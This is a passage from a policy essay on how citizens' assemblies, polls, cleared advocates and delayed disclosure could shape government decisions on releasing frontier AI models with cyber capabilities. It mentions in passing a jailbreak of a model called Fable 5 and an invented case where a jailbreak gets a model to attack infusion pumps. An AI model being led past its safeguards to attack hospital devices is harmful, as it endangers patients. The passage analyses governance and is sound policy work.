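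Organisers' rules can also affect the result, even when they are reasonable. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, asked 1,000 Americans what they most wanted to ensure in making AI safe. Participants compared statements two at a time and could add their own. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool. They also removed suggestions they couldn't act on, such as one that humanity shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all.

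The organisers did this in good faith, to get results that could guide tests of AI models. But some people hold the opinion they removed, and nobody could vote for it. On the other hand, participants wrote all five top-ranked statements, so the organisers evidently didn't pick the winners by writing most of the options. They also published their rules, so outsiders can spot the problem.

AI companies and security agencies employ the people best able to write a briefing on cyber risk, but have a stake in the answer. Hospitals and independent researchers would need a chance to correct the briefing.

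### Two Stanford deliberations in late 2025

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberative poll on AI rules. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people. Topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build or use it. The poll did not focus on generative AI, the kind that can write an exploit.

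The lab's summary doesn't cover how opinions changed or who paid for the poll. The sample sizes limit what the poll could detect. If opinion were evenly divided and the samples were random, the final answers of the two national groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points to stand out from chance, and those of the two Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing each person's second answer with their first can reduce those margins, but the poll could still miss a modest change of opinion in Colorado.

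The next month, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

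Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. In discussion, they were open to riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred an agent that asked about their cultural norms to one that guessed from their location or language.

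The forum shows that people can set conditions for a technology as well as approve or reject it. However, the two accounts describe the findings in words and don't include how many people changed their minds, whether there was a control group, or who paid. Meta's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which suits companies building agents. Someone who thought companies should delay agents altogether might have started with a different question.

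Meta has worked with the lab on several such forums. One, on wearable AI devices, involved 300 Americans and 250 Indians, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. The company clearly finds the forums useful for designing products. It is less clear from them what would happen if the public asked for something that would cost Meta a lot of money.

### What became of the earlier exercises

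The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI was the country's first national assembly on AI governance. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states met by video for eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. The participants studied AI systems built from health records, images of faces, browsing histories and government data.

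Most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when AI causes harm. They blamed users for misuse, but more of them thought the companies that build and deploy a system should answer for the harm it does. By the end, nearly all felt they could explain to someone else what AI is and does, though Zhang, whose team ran the assembly, gives no test scores. Zhang urged federal agencies to use assemblies when they write AI rules and asked public science and humanities funds to pay for them, so that the assemblies wouldn't depend on companies. This advice seems to have had little effect in Washington, since the June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't even provide for public comment.

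OpenAI took part in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise as a "committed audience", meaning it promised to consider the results and respond. The statement participants ranked highest was about relying too much on technology they didn't understand. They generally cared more about good oversight than about any single danger, and ranked complaints about excessive regulation lowest. Most participants never discussed these issues with one another. Six participants met OpenAI at a round table, where one said her own use of ChatGPT was becoming a kind of dependency.

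OpenAI replied that overreliance needed better testing and clearer explanation, and listed work it was already doing, but didn't promise a specific change. Grants from the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and other donors paid for the Collective Intelligence Project's work. The group has since run more rounds of public input and joined Stanford's forum on agents, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

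Anthropic went further that year. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for an AI model's behaviour, then trained a model on the results. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

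OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, had a similar fate. In 2023 it funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that combined public dialogue with expert review, used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into draft rules and ended with a public vote. It could involve more than 1,500 people in two weeks for around $10,000. Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, thinks it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. She designs and promotes citizens' assemblies, so she may be hard to satisfy. But cost is a poor excuse for a company of that size when a trial is this cheap.

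### The missing exercise on cyber risk

The closest the public has come to deliberating on AI cyber risk is probably a European panel on democratic resilience. About 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries finished the three-month panel in November 2026. They discussed AI, dependence on foreign technology and preparing for crises, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations under headings such as reliable information, safer online spaces and political transparency, but none of the headings deals with who gets a powerful model first.

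Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise wanted to prevent misuse more than any other specific kind of risk. Misuse included hacking, but also scams, hate speech, disinformation and weapons, and the participants finished almost three years before Mythos Preview. Their ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how they would weigh a closed emergency ward against a delayed product.

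This gap makes it hard to predict how a cyber deliberation would go. The other exercises are somewhat encouraging, since lay people discussed health algorithms and AI agents sensibly. But people can picture themselves using those tools. Most never see the unpatched software behind a hospital's front desk, so participants would depend more on the briefing, and a slanted one would do more damage.

### What ordinary polls can tell

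Opinion polls are much cheaper and can cover many more questions. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which researches public opinion on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65% wanted mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The current US scheme is officially voluntary. 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. The survey ended the day before the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, so it can't show how people reacted.

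The institute wrote the questions itself. Most were forced choices between two policies, and the alternatives made a large difference.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
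| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Voters' support for banning more powerful AI depended on the alternative they were offered. Most chose a ban in the third row, but about one in five did in the second row, where the alternative was safety standards. Support for banning data centres also fell by 19 points when the alternative changed, although the wording of the ban stayed the same.

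The standards option also mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. This wording probably made the standards option more appealing. The institute did publish its full wording and try several versions. Across eight of them, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, so the general preference looks solid, although the exact level of support is unclear. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The stated margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance, but not any systematic differences between people who join such panels and everyone else.

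Other sponsors have used more leading questions. An online poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI could be dangerous, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% of adults agreed. The next question listed is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. If people answered in that order, the mention of nuclear weapons may have influenced their answers.

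Some surveys explain the subject before asking for opinions. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents a short introduction to AI, from early computer programs to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such an introduction helps people who know little about AI, but respondents still don't have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees.

Polls seem good at showing that people want action, but they are much worse at showing which action. According to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but few agree on what should come first or whom to trust with it. Ruth and Daniel, who disagreed earlier about the 90-day delay, could both tell a pollster that they want required government review, but they would still disagree about whether to release the model.

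Deliberating groups can make specific recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an assembly that wanted a legal test for private companies seeking to use Scottish health records. Companies would have to show a public benefit, judged by the value to society, business and science. An official could turn that into a rule much more easily than a finding that most people worry about privacy. For cyber risk, the equivalent might be a minimum head start for hospitals' suppliers, with exceptions the members had debated.

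### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

In summer 2026 Landemore proposed a worldwide public deliberation on AI. She would have preferred to spend several years holding assemblies in as many countries as possible, but feared that AI was developing too fast for that. Her plan therefore has three tiers that run at different speeds.

The first tier would use the big AI companies' chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into an interim statement within months, with separate results by region where people disagree. In the second tier, people from different countries would discuss the interim statement online, with AI systems facilitating. Participants could correct or replace the models' reasoning. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, ideally with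 referendums, leading to a global citizens' assembly that could approve, amend or discard the earlier text.

No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners and other governments can still cite against the many governments that violate it.

Parts of this already work. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Meta's 2022 forum put almost 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups. Ireland and France have held national assemblies. Combining these methods at a scale thousands of times larger is untested.

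#### Can chatbot users speak for everyone?

More than a billion people use chatbots, but most of humanity doesn't. A larger sample can't correct for that. Suppose that a quarter of people use chatbots, that 70% of users want fast releases and that 40% of non-users do. These figures are invented, but with them the consultation would report 70% support whether it reached a thousand users or a billion. Support in the whole population would be

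0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%

so a large majority among users would hide a minority overall.

Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That is true, but the correction took a very long time, and the people left out lived under the rules meanwhile. Her better answer is the third tier, where organisers can choose people by lot whether or not they use AI.

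#### Can AI models summarise people fairly?

Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A model like this that summarised everyone's answers might skew the summary towards its own values. She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that people can check a record of the models' disagreements.

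Experiments by Google DeepMind and a University of Chicago researcher give some reason for caution about that. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents represent people in discussions about how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. They measured a person's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched that person's own:

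similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved more of their goals than agents using any of the four other models, and agents using Mistral Large achieved less. In a debate between models, the final text could therefore depend partly on which company's model argued best, and a person with a pushier agent would have more say.

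The same researchers then asked 746 people to try three methods. In the first, participants joined the discussion themselves. In the second, an agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, much as in a simple version of Landemore's first tier. Most preferred to take part themselves. Compared with the single model, representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap with direct participation in satisfaction and 82% in perceived fairness. However, the "direct" discussion put one person among four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a discussion with other humans. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

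Replacing people with AI agents in public deliberation has worked badly so far. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) created 498 AI agents from participants' records and had them debate in groups of six. The agents' opinions didn't match those of the real panel at the start, and they didn't change in the same way. A government in a hurry might be tempted to use simulated citizens, though Landemore isn't proposing this.

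#### Who would control the process?

The companies would own the chatbots that ask the questions and the models that combine the answers, and they have a great deal to lose from some answers. A company could keep an awkward question out of the first tier without anyone noticing, which is a more serious version of the problem with the statements that the Collective Intelligence Project removed. Landemore wants governments to supply money, official standing and a commitment to act. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the process doesn't end up belonging to the companies that started it.

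By September, Landemore was putting more weight on independence. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this trust requires inspections and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators can't fill that role if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. The same reasoning counts against letting those companies run the first tier of a public consultation.

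A different criticism applies to all three tiers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to temporary groups chosen by lot, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. There is good reason to connect the two, because a union or patients' group can keep following up an assembly's recommendations after the assembly has disbanded.

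Landemore's plan may be too general for AI cyber risk. A worldwide statement that AI should never endanger hospitals would probably win huge support, but it wouldn't help an official decide between 30 and 90 days. Regional or national groups with a narrower question could help that official sooner.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

In July 2026, during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a coalition of campaigners and researchers published a proposal for a "citizens' track" that would build public participation into AI diplomacy. Local and national groups would hold their own deliberations, and international bodies would create "docking points" in their work where officials hear the results and engage with them. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes docking points as the link between community assemblies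 and global talks.

Under the plan summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, leaders would commit to the docking points, funders would pay for both local assemblies and the organisation that connects them, and practitioners would share good briefing materials. Small countries could then adapt an existing briefing on AI instead of paying experts to write one.

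The campaign can draw on more than 80 examples of public participation in AI, collected in a case book launched alongside the proposal (Connected by Data, *Tim weeknotes*, 2026). Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, distinguishes three formats in *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*: short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. A hospital's staff could hold a conversation in an afternoon, though its conclusions would carry less weight than those of people chosen by lot who deliberate for several days.

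According to Citizens' Track on AI, in September the campaign was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

The citizens' track depends much less on AI companies than Landemore's first tier does, and it can reach people who don't use chatbots. It is also slower, and if communities choose their own questions, their results may be hard to combine. Its largest weakness is its link to the UN dialogue, which decides so little that even a well-designed docking point there would connect the public only to a discussion. A docking point at the Commerce Department or Anthropic would let participants influence decisions about access more directly, but the proposal concentrates on international forums.

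## Can deliberation work when facts are secret and time is short?

If the Commerce Department agreed to hear from a citizens' assembly, its officials couldn't tell the members some of the most important facts and often couldn't wait for their answer.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that controls hospital infusion pumps, and no patch exists yet. Members would want to know which pumps have the flaw, how many hospitals use them and how hard the attack is, and an attacker would want the same information. Even if criminals learned only that the problem lies in infusion pumps, they would know where to point their own models. With 150 members and no security clearances, somebody could reveal that much by accident.

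The government's tests are secret too. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers "can't see or contest" the benchmark that decides whether their model is covered. If the company that built a model can't see the test, a randomly chosen member of the public is unlikely to see it either. The lawyer Katherine Forrest suggests in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026) that the benchmarks may never be made public. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer who had the questions could train a model to do badly on them.

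Government decisions can also move too fast for a citizens' panel. The June order allows up to 30 days for government review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the June export directive, while the recent European citizens' panel took three months. A panel of that length that began on the day of the directive would have reported in September, more than two months after users regained access to Fable 5.

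Secrecy and time pressure are harder to handle together than separately. If there were plenty of time, an assembly could wait for the patch and then see everything. Officials who were short of time but had no secrets to protect could quickly consult thousands of people online, as the Dutch government did during the pandemic. Neither option is available in a real emergency. If officials consult people anyway, they have to choose which facts to release, and the public may end up endorsing a decision that officials had already made.

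Landemore's plan to start with a fast online consultation would help when time is short, but even that would take months, and it doesn't address secrecy.

### Dividing the work into four tasks

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) instead considers which parts of the work an assembly should do at all. Xiyue would have the public state the values and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose the technical incident, and officials would choose the emergency response within bounds that an assembly had set beforehand.

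The public does seem well suited to stating values. Ruth didn't need to know about any particular flaw to say that a small hospital's losses should count five times. Members would need realistic cases to discuss, and organisers could draw these from flaws that vendors patched long ago. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while arguing about who should bear the burden. Climate policy involves few secrets, though, and the convention's members didn't have to decide before an attacker could act.

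An assembly would have to state its values in a form that officials can still use when the facts have changed. In the example of the 90-day delay, Ruth's values favoured waiting if small hospitals installed patches promptly and releasing immediately if they didn't. An assembly that voted only for a 90-day delay could get the opposite of what its members wanted. It would do better to say how much weight hospitals' losses should get, or to set a condition such as the share of hospitals that must have the patch.

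Xiyue is right to leave diagnosis to specialists. In June, specialists had to work out within days whether the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers anything new, and no lay group could have helped much. But the specialists also had to decide how sure to be before calling the jailbreak dangerous, which is partly a value judgement. An assembly could set that threshold in advance too, by saying whether officials should act on a 10% chance of danger or wait for stronger evidence.

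Limits on an emergency response work only if they are specific. Almost any official can claim to have acted "proportionately", whereas compliance with a 14-day limit on shutdowns is easy to check.

I expect the review to be the hardest of these jobs to hand to the public, though Xiyue treats it as a natural fit.

Reviewing an incident requires much of the same sensitive information as diagnosing it. If a group were asked today whether the June directive was justified, it would have Anthropic's account and very little from the government. The public can judge officials' conduct only if somebody releases the evidence or someone the public trusts has seen it.

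### How Britain put numbers on nuclear risk

Britain has tried setting risk limits openly for nuclear power, which also frightens people and involves secrets. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield finished a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He concluded that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that people had too little information to form an opinion. He told the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. Many experts at the time thought the subject was too difficult for the public, or feared that discussing it would only provoke objections.

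The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguished *tolerable* risks from acceptable ones. People live with a tolerable risk to get some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They take an acceptable risk more or less as it is. The 1992 version gave these figures.

| Yearly risk of death | What it applies to | How HSE reached it |
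|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers already accepted; a few small groups, such as divers, faced more |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear station | Taken from a later inquiry, and achievable with new designs |
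| 1 in 1 million | The level below which further spending on safety isn't needed | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which hardly changes how people behave |

Between the limits and the bottom figure, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost.

The regulator mostly worked from risks that people already ran, and then used its judgement. It didn't ask a representative group what risks they would tolerate. The public could comment until 6 May 1988, and in July a minister told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had done so (Hansard, 1988).

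Publication let outsiders dispute the numbers. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into another station at Hinkley Point, wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public, ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE adopted his figure for new nuclear stations but not for industry as a whole. It rejected his proposed average of 1 in 5,000 for workers as a regulatory standard, because the average depends on whether one counts contractors and staff who never go near radiation. HSE also left Parliament and the public to make the final judgment about nuclear power's benefits and risks. Other regulators later adopted HSE's approach, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*.

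The precedent partly answers the objection about urgency. HSE issued its revised limits when nobody was about to propose a new station, so no company had a construction date at stake. An AI regulator could likewise set limits between releases, though it couldn't take the six years that passed between Layfield's report and the revision. Publishing such limits would also reveal little, because a rule about how often a country will tolerate a wave of hospital shutdowns contains nothing useful to an attacker.

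Applying the numbers to AI would be much harder. HSE could draw on death rates for miners and drivers, but there is no similar record for attackers using a new model. HSE had the same problem with very rare nuclear disasters, so it compared them with other disasters the country already guarded against. For instance, engineers had designed the Thames Barrier so that the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it was below 1 in 1,000. For cyber risk, the 2017 worm that disrupted English hospitals could serve as the reference event. An assembly could say how often it would tolerate another such event, and how much it would let AI models add to the chance.

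HSE also saw that a limit for each plant can obscure the combined risk from all of them. It still settled for a limit on each plant because it couldn't say how many reactors the country might build. An overall limit matters more for AI because companies release models far more often than anyone builds a reactor. Ten models that each add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster together add nearly 1 in 100, which is the risk creep described earlier.

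### Advocates who can see the secrets

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, works almost entirely in secret and normally hears only from the government. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of NSA surveillance, Congress told the court to appoint an outside adviser with a security clearance, called an *amicus curiae*, in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. Judges can decline to do so if they find it "not appropriate". The panel of advisers had five part-time lawyers in 2021, according to *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021).

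*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) studied roughly the first five years and called the record "mixed at best". It counted 17 appointments in 13 cases, compared with two in the 35 years before Snowden. Judges mostly rejected the advisers' arguments and required changes only when the evidence that agencies had broken the rules was overwhelming. In one early case, a judge admitted that the legal question was new or significant but appointed nobody, because he thought the answer was obvious. One member of the panel resigned after more than two years without a case.

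Patel and Koreh wanted advocates who would restrain surveillance, so they count it as a disappointment when the advisers agreed with the government, though the government may sometimes have been right. They do credit the advisers with making judges answer civil liberties arguments in writing, and the public could later read some of those answers.

More recent figures look a little better. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven adviser appointments in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. Most applications concern particular targets and probably raise no new legal question, so the small number doesn't show that the court appoints advisers too rarely. A 2024 law also requires the court to appoint an adviser for its yearly review of Section 702, a large warrantless surveillance programme, unless the judge finds that inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay.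 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credits an adviser in one such review with winning extra limits on what officials may disclose about Americans during border vetting.

Who serves as an adviser matters a great deal. Most civil liberties activists have no security clearance and wouldn't accept the secrecy that comes with one, according to The Intercept's *Secret Surveillance Court Picks First Outsider* (2015). Patel and Koreh found that the panel was weighted towards former national security officials and prosecutors. Goitein (2026) complained to Congress that the 2024 law tilted selection further towards these groups and narrowed the issues advisers may raise.

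An advocate with a security clearance could represent hospitals, utilities and the public during a model's review. The June order already puts confidentiality and non-disclosure conditions on the government's access to models, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, and the advocate would have to accept similar ones. The court's experience suggests that the appointment should be compulsory and that someone other than the NSA should make it. A former prosecutor probably doesn't know how a hospital installs a patch, so at least one advocate should have that knowledge.

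The advocate could also help an assembly. Members can't tell whether the secret evidence contradicts their briefing, but an advocate who has read both could warn them if the briefing was misleading, without explaining why.

An administration can also weaken this kind of oversight. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that examines surveillance programmes, should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. By April 2026 it had one, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's report that month suggested that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. That may be correct, but one member's approval reassures people much less than a full board's agreement would.

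### Publishing the evidence later

Most cyber secrets become less useful to attackers over time. Once a vendor has patched a flaw and users have installed the update, officials can usually explain the danger. Coordinated disclosure has worked this way for years, and a government could likewise disclose its reasons for restricting a model once it is safe to do so.

Officials could also publish a hash of the written decision on the day they make it, so that once the decision is released, anyone could check that those reasons had not been changed. Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw it logs.

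The surveillance court also shows how delayed publication can fail. On 17 March 2026 it signed an opinion on Section 702 that, according to Senator Ron Wyden, found "major compliance problems". The government had until 13 September, 180 days later, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. It did neither, even though Congress was debating whether to renew the programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, suggested that the opinion could strengthen the case for reform, which would give the administration a motive to withhold it. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November.

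A vendor can't stop Google's Project Zero from publishing a flaw when the deadline passes, but the officials who missed the September deadline controlled the document themselves. Under a better rule for AI decisions, a court or an inspector general would receive a copy and publish it on the due date unless a judge agreed to a delay.

### One release, from limits to review

An invented release shows how these pieces could fit together. The dates and figures are illustrative.

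| Date | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | An assembly proposes limits | The briefing, the debates and the vote |
| June | Congress approves them | The limits |
| 1 to 30 September | Government testers review a new model | The deadline and the name of the official in charge |
| 1 October to 29 December | Software makers and hospitals' suppliers use the model to find and patch flaws | The list of partners and the share of hospitals with patches installed |
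| 30 December | The developer releases the model to everyone | A summary of the risk estimate |
| 12 January | Officials suspend access | What they suspended, and when the suspension ends |
| 14 January | They give written reasons to the advocate and Congress | A hash of the reasons |
| 21 February | An inspector general publishes the reasons | The reasons and the details of the flaw |
| April | A new citizens' panel reviews the decision | The evidence and the panel's findings |

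The assembly chooses a wave of attacks that closes 50 hospitals for a day as its reference event. It decides that all frontier models together may add no more than 1 in 50 to the yearly chance of such an event, and officials allot half of that, 1 in 100, to this model. Members also decide that if the testers' range of estimates crosses the limit, the developer has to wait while defenders patch.

In September the testers estimate that immediate release would add a 1 in 300 chance, with a range from 1 in 150 to 1 in 900. The cleared advocate notices that they assumed small hospitals install patches within a month, and a hospital technician says it takes closer to four months. The testers redo the calculation and get 1 in 120, with a range from 1 in 60 to 1 in 400. Part of the range is now above the limit of 1 in 100, so the suppliers get a head start. By late December enough hospitals have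 the patches to bring the whole range below the limit, and the developer goes ahead with the release.

On Friday 12 January, a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets the model to attack infusion pumps through a previously unknown flaw. Officials have hours to respond and don't consult the public. The limits let them suspend access for up to 14 days, provided verified hospitals and incident responders can still use the model. They sign a suspension order that evening and send their written reasons by Sunday. The pump maker ships a patch on 22 January, the developer fixes its safeguard, and access returns on 24 January. The reasons become public 30 days after the patch.

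In April the panel asks whether officials stayed within the limits and whether the limits were adequate. Suppose it learns that three hospitals lost access because nobody had verified them in advance. Officials followed the rule, but the rule relied on a register that didn't exist. The panel could recommend creating one before the next release.

### Where the plan could fail

The assembly in this example considered hospital shutdowns. If the next model helped someone break widely used encryption, spies could read encrypted records they had copied earlier, and no hospital would need to close. The estimate for the reference event might hardly change, so officials would face a serious danger that no limit covered.

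The limits would therefore need a clause for events that nobody foresaw. It might let officials act for seven days, half the normal period, before needing approval from Congress or a judge. Officials would be tempted to call any awkward case unforeseen, so the advocate should be able to challenge that claim.

Forrest points out that acting after release won't always work, particularly with open-source models. An assembly would have to set a stricter limit for open models before release, or accept that officials won't be able to suspend them afterward.

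The calendar also depends on people doing their part on time. A developer can decline the September review while it remains voluntary. A pump maker that has gone out of business will never ship a patch, so officials need a final date for publishing their reasons, with the technical details removed if necessary. And if the advocate's post is empty, officials shouldn't be able to renew a suspension, or they would gain from leaving it vacant. (What should happen to officials or companies that simply break the limits is a separate problem.)

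Hindsight could mislead the April panel. If the jailbreak turned out to be harmless, the suspension would look foolish even if officials had good reason to fear the jailbreak at the time. Ignoring a serious warning would look sensible if nothing bad happened. The written reasons help because they record what officials knew and didn't know on 12 January.

The limits will also go out of date. By April the assembly's work will be a year old, which is a long time when models improve this quickly. A smaller group could revisit the limits every year, starting with the cases in which officials had to use the clause for unforeseen events.

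## What would hold the decision-makers to account?

Limits on risk are of little use if officials or companies can break them without consequences. Suppose an assembly has set a 14-day limit on emergency shutdowns, as in the invented release above, and officials keep a model offline for 20 days. Holding them to account requires a stated limit, a record of how long the shutdown lasted, a body that can make an official explain it, and a consequence if the explanation is poor. Hatheway (2026) made the point about consequences a month before the June order, arguing in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that merely reviewing a model isn't meaningful oversight.

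### Published rules and written reasons

Accountability for the US government's decisions about frontier models is weakest at the first step, because the August framework is unpublished and outsiders have no standard to hold officials to. In June, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote in *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to win approval.

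The record is also thin. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares two accounts of the June export controls. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and turned up a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. The two sides then settled without any neutral body deciding who was right.

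Written reasons would have helped, even with the technical details removed. Without them, according to the Center for American Progress, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the current rules outsiders would have no good way to find out.

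A written decision also shows who made it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after the 30-day review. The developer can apparently go ahead, though it might face legal or financial retaliation. The Brennan Center also cites reports that Sacks, after leaving his White House post, helped persuade Trump to hold back the order until the review shrank from 90 days to 30. Nobody can question an informal adviser about a decision that someone else signed, so a useful record would include the outsiders whom officials consulted.

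Publishing the framework would be a real improvement, but the executive branch could still change it quickly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a CISA fact sheet on 14 August greatly reduced the role of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse only weeks after its launch. Gold Eagle would now mainly sort and deduplicate reports before passing them to an existing platform. That change may be sensible, but *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less stable and less accountable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

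### What could a court do?

Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government (section 5(c), as printed in the Federal Register). If the NSA kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the developer couldn't sue the government for violating the order. A hospital couldn't sue either if officials ignored the instruction to help rural hospitals get security tools. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders, and it doesn't protect officials who break some other law.

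People who challenge a federal decision in court usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or that skip a required step. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this review, so a company that received a letter like Anthropic's would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their authority under the export statute or violated the Constitution.

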